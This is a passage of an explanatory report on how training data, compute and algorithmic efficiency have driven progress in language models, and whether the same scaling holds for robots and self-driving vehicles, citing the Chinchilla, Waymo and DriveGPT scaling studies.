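# Data, computing power and algorithms as limits on the deployment of robots and self-driving vehicles

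## What are training data, compute and algorithmic efficiency?

Self-driving vehicles and newer robots run on machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Training compute is the total calculation developers use for this learning. Algorithmic efficiency is how little data or compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

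Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improved quickly while their developers increased training data, computing power and algorithmic efficiency. According to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, models have consistently got better as developers used more data, computing power and electricity. Cars and robot arms differ from language models because they move through the physical world and can damage it. How much has each ingredient contributed to progress so far? Do the same ingredients work as well for machines that move and handle things? How soon will such machines do paid work without a person watching them? Answering these questions requires a few definitions and one calculation.

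### How a model learns

Nearly all current models are neural networks, layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, and these strengths make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When the model makes a mistake during training, the learning procedure changes the strengths so that the model does a little better (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

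The cycle is simplest in a language model. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. Given "the cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The loss measures the prediction error and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 25%, the loss is about 1.39. At 50% the loss would be about 0.69, and at 100% zero. The training procedure then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts the parameter a small step in that direction. It repeats this process many times on more text.

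A model can lower its training loss by memorising the training examples, so developers also measure the loss on examples that they kept out of training. This held-out loss is the one that matters for most purposes, and researchers usually plot it to see whether more data helped.

### Counting data and compute

The natural unit of text data is the token, but robotics has no settled unit. Some developers count hours of recording, and others count episodes, which are single attempts at a task. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveyed 43 works on robots that handle objects. Only 16 gave a single count of robot episodes, and several gave only hours or a phrase such as "thousands of hours". A large count can also mislead, because a thousand recordings of one cup on one table hold much less information than a thousand recordings from different kitchens.

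Compute has a cleaner unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most models a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model that writes code, sets out the derivation. To make its prediction, the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out the corrections afterwards takes about twice as many, or four, because training has to trace the error back both to the parameters and to the numbers that passed through them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied the same rule but left out the parameters used only to look up tokens in a table,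 since those require almost no arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the example of a translation model with about 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it in 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, or about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is about 7 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from the lookup tables, which hold about 62 million of the parameters. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18. A V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, would take a little over two days to train the model at 30% of that speed.

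The rule counts every token processed, including repeats. Training on the same recordings five times uses five times as much compute as training on them once, but adds no data. This matters more for robots than for chatbots, since a developer with few recordings can always make more passes over them.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it requires comparing training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses two measures: the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, uses the first. If an old method needs 8 × 10^20 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 2 × 10^20, the new method is four times as efficient in compute, but not necessarily in data. A method that reaches the same performance with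 a quarter of the recordings, but processes each one many more times, saves data and might save no compute. It would still be very useful to a developer whose recordings are expensive and whose chips are idle.

### The arithmetic of a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to the amount of data, parameters or compute. In its simplest form, the error is proportional to D^(−a), where D is the amount of data and the exponent a determines how steeply the error falls. Kaplan and colleagues wrote their law for data in this form, which is a downward-sloping straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes.

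To halve the error, D must grow by a factor f such that f^(−a) = 1/2, so f = 2^(1/a). Cutting the error to a tenth requires D to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a).

| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.3 | about 10 times as much | about 2,150 times as much |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

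Small differences in the exponent therefore determine whether a developer can reach a goal with a larger budget or not at all. Each halving of the error multiplies the data required by the same factor. At an exponent of 0.3, that factor is about 10, so a developer with 1,000 hours of recordings needs about 10,000 hours to halve the error and about 100,000 to halve it again.

The formula merely describes past runs, and it holds only when data is the limiting factor. If the model has too few parameters, or the developer stops training early, extra data reduces the error less than the exponent implies. Fuller versions add a term for model size and a minimum error that remains however much data is used.

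The usual calculations also make assumptions that fit text better than movement. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, points out that they treat every unit of data as equally informative, compute as the only cost, and a lower loss as the sign of a better model. But robot recordings are very similar to one another, so an extra one may add little information. Collecting them also uses up robots and people's working hours, which a FLOP count leaves out. And a policy with a slightly lower loss predicts movements closer to the recorded ones, but may drop just as many cups.

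### When the output is a movement

A policy is the model that turns what a machine senses into what it does next. The typical robot policy that Kadam and Parsa describe takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the current positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short sequence of actions. Training can work much as it does for text. The policy predicts a movement, the loss measures how far the prediction is from the recorded movement, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters.

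The difference comes when the policy runs in a loop with sensors and motors, where each action changes what the cameras see next. Suppose a gripper reaching for a cup drifts a centimetre to the left. The next image shows the cup from an angle that appeared in none of the recordings, because the person who made them never drifted there. The policy's next prediction is likely to be worse, which takes the gripper further off course. Predicting several actions at once slows this build-up of errors but does not remove it. A language model also reads its own output as it writes, so its errors can build up in a similar way, but a user can delete a bad paragraph and start again. *Physical AI* stresses that real objects cannot be reset so easily, since someone has to clean up a spill.

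A language model learns to predict the next word, which is already in the text it trains on. A policy that learns by imitation needs recordings that include actions. A video of someone pouring tea shows where the hand went, but not the force of the grip or the commands that a robot's motors would need. Driving is easier because the path that a human driver took can stand in for the action, and a car with the right sensors records that path. For a robot hand, someone usually has to produce the action data deliberately.

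The standard way to collect training data for robots is to record demonstrations of a task, from which a policy can learn. People often record them by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly while the system stores the camera images and the commands. Other methods cost less but capture less of what the robot needs.

Developers try to get more out of scarce demonstrations by starting from a model already trained on other data. A robot foundation model is a policy that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. A vision-language-action model is a robot foundation model built on a model already trained on images and text, so it can draw on what that model learned about objects such as mugs before it controls a robot arm. Most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa. A world model predicts what will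 happen next, given the present scene and an action. Developers can use one to compare possible actions before the machine moves, generate artificial training data, or test a policy without a real robot.

Tests of a policy that controls a machine can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test compares the policy's predictions with a recording, while a closed-loop test lets the machine act, in simulation or in reality, and respond to the results. *CriticalScenes* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous traffic scenes, notes that open-loop scores are convenient but miss the feedback between a vehicle's actions and the scene around it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving systems, explains that an open-loop test scores the policy only in situations that the expert driver got into, whereas a closed-loop test scores it in situations that it gets itself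 into. Open-loop tests can also mark down good driving. If the recorded driver passed a parked van on the left and the policy would have waited behind it, the policy loses points for a safe choice.

The results of closed-loop tests in simulation depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the world. A policy trained in simulation often performs worse on a real machine, a loss researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Still, when open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree, the closed-loop score is a more direct measure of whether the machine can do the job.

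### What counts as deployment

Deploying software mostly means making it available to users. Deployment needs a stricter definition for robots and self-driving vehicles, which must work for paying users without a person watching them in order to step in. A remote helper may still respond to a stuck vehicle's request for advice, but a machine does not count as deployed if a remote operator steers it or guides its hands, because the operator is then doing the work.

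California's law comes close to this definition for road vehicles. Under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, deployment covers use on public roads by members of the public, sale, lease, and carrying people or goods for a fee, all outside a testing programme. The department adopted the current version on April 28, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The legal term is wider in one respect, since it includes cars that still need a person in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

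The rules also require several steps between a working prototype and a deployed vehicle. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver on board and then without a driver before it can apply to deploy, and each testing phase requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also name an operating area, meaning the places and conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside that area. A deployed vehicle may therefore drive itself only in certain districts of a single city.

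Robots pass through similar stages, though the boundaries are less clear. In a demo, a company shows a machine doing a task for an audience or a camera. (Demos are different from the recorded demonstrations used to train policies.) The company picks the task and the setting and can film as many attempts as it likes, so a demo is evidence that the machine can succeed, but almost no evidence of how often it does. A pilot puts the machine in a customer's building for a limited trial, usually with the supplier's staff close by. The customer may well pay for the trial, so payment alone doesn't show that a robot has moved beyond a pilot. A warehouse robot is still in a pilot if a technician has to stand next to it to free it whenever it jams, however many boxes it moves.

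## How much did each contribute to past AI progress?

Most attempts to estimate how much data, compute and algorithms each contributed to AI progress study language models, because progress in all three is best documented there. Growth in compute is the largest contribution that researchers can measure. Better data and algorithms also mattered a great deal, but the biggest algorithmic improvements had their full effect only because developers had more compute.

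### Growth since 2012

Epoch AI keeps a database of machine-learning models with estimates of the compute and data used to train each one. Seven language models from the database show how much both have changed.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Dataset size (words or tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM LM (RWTH Aachen) | 2012 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 27 million |
| Transformer (Google) | 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1.9 billion |
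| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 370 billion |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.9 trillion |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 30 trillion |

From the first row to the last, compute grew by a factor of about 3 billion and dataset size by a factor of about a million. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used even more compute, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers rarely publish these figures now. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an outside analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest 2026 runs will use near 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

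According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising roughly 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar spent on chips now buys more computing power. Language datasets have grown about 3.7-fold a year.

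A training run's compute depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI found that, for leading models since 2018, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Because these rates multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated on a logarithmic scale. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

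Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to end. Chips and methods improve while a run is under way, so beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months. Runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the limit around 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5.

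Developers could make up the difference with more chips, at least for a while. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs that grow fivefold each year therefore take up a rising share of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so there is still some room for growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that this share may become much larger within a few years, and that the leading developers' computing power could then grow only about as fast as chip production. Production would be hard to speed up much further, because capital spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year.

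### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

These growth rates describe the inputs developers used. To measure each input's effect on performance, researchers trained many models while varying the inputs separately.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly as either number rose, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 1,500 times as much data. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference by comparison. Raising parameters or data alone brought diminishing returns, so developers had to increase both.

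Researchers then disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of it on larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as much data. Many developers did roughly this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

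Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the large language models of the time were much too large for the amount of data they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, but a model stopped partway through a long schedule performs worse than one whose schedule was meant to end there. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small.

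To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also did better on most of the other tests, though this is only one comparison at large scale.

### Why compute helps little when data is short

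Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a limited model, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

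For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.16, so the loss is about 1.94. If the developer had only a thousandth of the data, or 1.4 billion tokens, the model penalty would stay the same, but the data penalty would rise to about 1.13 and the loss to 2.90. With ten times the compute, the developer could train a model ten times larger on the same data, but this would reduce the loss by only about 0.05. Using that compute to train the original model on ten times as much data, with none repeated, would reduce the loss by about 0.54.

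| Parameters | Tokens | Loss with the published constants | Loss with the 2024 refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.90 | 2.84 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 billion | 2.86 | 2.79 |
| 70 billion | 14 billion | 2.37 | 2.30 |

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on geometric average. At a loss of 2.90, the probability is 5.5%. Making the model ten times larger raises this to 5.7%, while making the dataset ten times larger raises it to 9.4%. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.08, the part due to limited model size. A developer with plenty of chips but few recordings faces much the same limit.

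The last column comes from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got noticeably different constants (1.8172, 482.01, 2085.43, 0.3478 and 0.3658). The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the data exponent to 0.28 had made the published fit worse. The original constants implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had actually used about 20, which is what the refit implies. The example's result is almost the same with either set of constants.

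This calculation applies the formula far outside the range where it fits well, though. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 billion tokens has 0.02 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. The true loss in the data-starved case is therefore probably above 2.90. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted.

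The example also assumes a single pass through the data, and more passes would help up to a point. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which repeating data helped at most as much as having 3 to 15 times as much data, and reaching the top of that range took a very wasteful number of passes. If repetition had the same effect as five times the data here, the loss would fall from 2.90 to about 2.49. That would be a much better use of compute than a larger model, but the loss would still be well above 1.94.

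### How much text is left

Language-model developers have so far avoided severe data shortages because people had already written so much text for other reasons. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index and the average amount of text per page. Their median estimate for 2024 was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates was good enough to use, but that developers could train on it several times. After these adjustments, the effective stock was about 400 trillion tokens, which they expected developers to exhaust between 2026 and 2032.

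The largest datasets have moved closer to that figure. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, according to Epoch AI's database. If datasets grew 3.7-fold a year from there, they would pass 400 trillion tokens in less than two years. At the slower historical rate measured by Villalobos and colleagues, 2.4-fold a year, they would take nearly three. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* predicts that a leading model in 2028 will have less than a quarter of the data it could use.

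Developers have added to the demand for training text by using far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computing power, but doesn't account for the computing power needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text takes more computing power to reach a given loss, but less to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter.

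### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe the quality of an algorithm directly, so researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual. They calculate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the simplest version of this model, capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the state of the algorithms. In practice, A includes everything except the quantity of compute, including better data and any errors in the estimates.

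One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition, using AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, as the standard. The compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year.

This method can give implausible estimates when there are few models to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this as an example of an estimate to reject.

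Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But they assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, when some have better algorithms and data than others. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated yearly rate of improvement to as little as a ninth.

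Algorithmic progress has probably been fast, but nobody can reliably say how fast. Epoch AI's survey of estimates found central values ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 20 a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. The error bars together run from 1.1 to 300. Across all stages of training, the survey's own guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though it says this guess might change from day to day.

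### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the methods directly. They took a small modern transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Even with allowances for improvements they had not tested, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000.

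They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a single efficiency figure cannot describe it.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their trend figure for notable models in 2023, gave the following breakdown.

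| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Does it grow with scale? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | about 3,360 times | |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times as large as that total, and better data may explain part of the gap.

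The figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a large factor because it relies on extrapolation. As Epoch AI notes, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over another five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have kept up for longer. The finding that transformers improve faster with scale seems more secure, since the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and an earlier study of speech models found the same pattern.

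If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the benefits of better methods went mostly to developers with large budgets. They suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress may have made training at 10^16 FLOP only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years. A field that trains small models cannot assume that it will get the efficiency gains of the largest language models.

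The measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline, because some efficiency gains depend on scale. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. If developers kept training larger ones without inventing anything new, this advantage would stay the same, so progress relative to an ordinary transformer would be zero. The same models would appear to gain 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows.

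*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges the same difficulty in its own estimates. Its main method assumes that a better algorithm raises capability by the same amount at every level of compute, but some algorithms may instead increase the gain from each additional unit of compute.

### Better data or better methods?

Most of these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. If a developer filters out spam and gets the same performance from half the compute, measured algorithmic efficiency doubles even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of the measured progress comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and increasingly to synthetic text that other models write for training.

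Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. They chose a publicly available recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the recipes on the datasets in many combinations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together, the two changes made training about 1.57 times more efficient each year, or 15 times over the whole period, so the gains partly overlapped.

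This is good evidence that data quality matters for small models. It is weaker evidence about the largest ones because, as Patel and Han acknowledge, a large model has more room to absorb mediocre text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Many improvements in method also kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit their experiment could not detect.

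### Why the shares are hard to separate

Comparing growth in orders of magnitude gives a rough division between compute and better methods. Training compute grew about 10 million times, or seven orders of magnitude, over roughly the period that Ho and colleagues studied. The 22,000-fold gain in efficiency they found is a little over four orders of magnitude. By this measure, compute accounts for about 60% of the combined growth and better methods for about 40%. With Gundlach and colleagues' total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, compute's share rises to about two-thirds.

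But the 40% credited to better methods includes gains that appeared only at large scale. If only improvements that work at any scale are counted, the share falls to about 4%. Most of the difference comes from gains that needed both a better method and more compute, and there is no correct way to divide those gains between the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough compute to use it, so it would make no sense to ask how much the algorithm contributed by itself.

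This calculation does not give data a separate share. It counts additional tokens as compute and improvements in data quality as algorithmic progress. In the table of seven models, larger datasets account for nearly two-thirds of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. It can therefore be fair to attribute most of the same progress to either compute or data.

Discovering better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined developers including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that they used most of their research compute for purposes other than training the final model. Developers need experiments to learn which ideas work, and some ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. Adding compute without good methods can also bring little improvement. Transformer's *Where have the really big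 AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

### What has changed since 2024

The scaling laws describe pretraining, but much of the recent progress came from what developers did after it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers used it to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

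OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's gains for 18 months therefore came from later training rather than from a bigger pretraining run.

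Reinforcement learning makes compute and data even harder to separate, because the model generates its own training examples by trial and error. In an early case, most of the training compute for DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero went to simulated games. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes both from its trend because they distort it. Developers with too few human examples can use this method if attempts take few resources and a computer can check the results.

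Reinforcement learning still requires data of another kind. Someone has to build environments, which consist of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them and the checks that score its attempts. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The starting model also has to be good enough to succeed occasionally, since a model that always fails has nothing to learn from. Millidge points out that language models reached this level through pretraining, so the success of reinforcement learning partly reflects earlier gains in data.

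Reasoning models also use more computation every time someone runs them. On several benchmarks, accuracy has risen roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model writes, so each equal improvement takes several times as many tokens as the last. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics questions as they would have from about 10 times more pretraining compute. However, a developer pays for pretraining once, but for the extra reasoning with every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that this burden may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. It also cautions that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, so this newer kind of training has no formula as well tested as Hoffmann and colleagues'.

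## Do self-driving systems improve with scale as language models did?

The prediction errors of driving models fall with more data and compute, along curves much like those of language models. It is less clear how much this improves the driving itself. Two studies from 2025 tested models of different scales in closed-loop simulation. Driving kept improving with scale in one study but stopped improving early in the other.

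### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, all with a human safety driver in control. The researchers split the recordings into 541 million overlapping examples. In each example, a model received five seconds of history and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. These could include the Waymo car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

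The model works much like a language model whose tokens are small movements. Waymo's perception software first turns the scene into a list of positions, speeds, road lines and traffic-light states, and the model takes that list as input instead of camera images.

The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets spanning a little over two orders of magnitude. They found the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a curve through these results:

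L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

C is training compute, a is a constant, b is a negative exponent, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A pure power law, without L∞, fitted clearly worse because progress slowed at the larger budgets. The remaining loss may reflect how unpredictable traffic is, and it may also come from the study's overlapping examples and simplified description of each scene.

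The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.63, and the best number of examples grew as C^0.44. The paper summarises this as model size growing about 1.5 times as fast as data, which is roughly the ratio of the two exponents. A developer with ten times the compute should use about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for language models would multiply both by about 3.2.

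At the same compute, though, the best driving model had about a fiftieth of the parameters of the best language model, so it needed far more data per parameter. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving takes less stored knowledge than language, and that models need a lot of data to learn the less common kinds of driving.

To check whether a lower loss meant better driving, the researchers briefly retrained the models to plan a path for the Waymo car alone and tested them in 30-second simulator runs. Ten times a second, the model sampled 128 possible paths, picked one and drove the first tenth of a second of it. Some of the surrounding traffic replayed recordings and some reacted to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute rose, again towards a minimum above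 zero.

Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* takes this as a sign that more data and compute can improve real-world performance. But the study did not test any of the models on a road and left out perception, a large part of driving. Its failure count includes both collisions and excessive caution, so collisions may have fallen more slowly than the total. Model size, data and compute grew together, so the closed-loop result does not show the effect of more data alone. The researchers add that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop performance.

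A Waymo car records the movements of surrounding drivers as well as its own, so it can collect more training data than its own driving provides. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, models trained only on other road users could still predict the Waymo car's movements. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles driven by the Waymo car itself. All the recordings came from Waymo's own sensors, so ordinary video of traffic might be less useful.

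### More data or larger models?

In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models at Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. They had 120 million segments of human driving from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and trained models with 1.5 million to 1.4 billion parameters. As in Waymo's study, the models received a processed description of the scene.

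The loss was proportional to D^(−0.102), where D is the number of examples. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.095 for text, so the loss fell about as slowly with more data in both cases. At an exponent of 0.102, halving the loss takes about 900 times as much data. Huang and colleagues estimated that another 350 million examples would reduce their best loss by 10%, and another 1.4 billion by 20%.

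Larger models helped only when there was enough data to train them. With up to 21 million examples, model size made almost no difference. With all 120 million, the loss fell as models grew to about 94 million parameters, then levelled off and eventually rose as the models began to memorise their examples. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was therefore far too large for the dataset, much as the Chinchilla formula predicts.

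Planned paths can improve greatly even when loss falls only modestly. The next table shows results for a model with 26 million parameters, where each measure is set to 100 for the smallest dataset.

| Training examples | Distance from the recorded path | Paths that leave the road | Paths that overlap another road user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 21 million | 56 | 33 | 27 |
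| 85 million | 50 | 24 | 22 |
| 120 million | 49 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the gain came from the first tenfold increase in data. All of these results are open-loop.

DriveGPT also drove a real car through dense city traffic, where it steered around double-parked vehicles and returned to its lane. Huang and colleagues used a model with only 8 million parameters, which could respond within 50 milliseconds. They showed examples of its driving but gave no failure rate and didn't compare it on the road with models of other sizes. The drives are evidence that such a model can control a car, but they don't show that scale made it safer.

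### Learning from camera images

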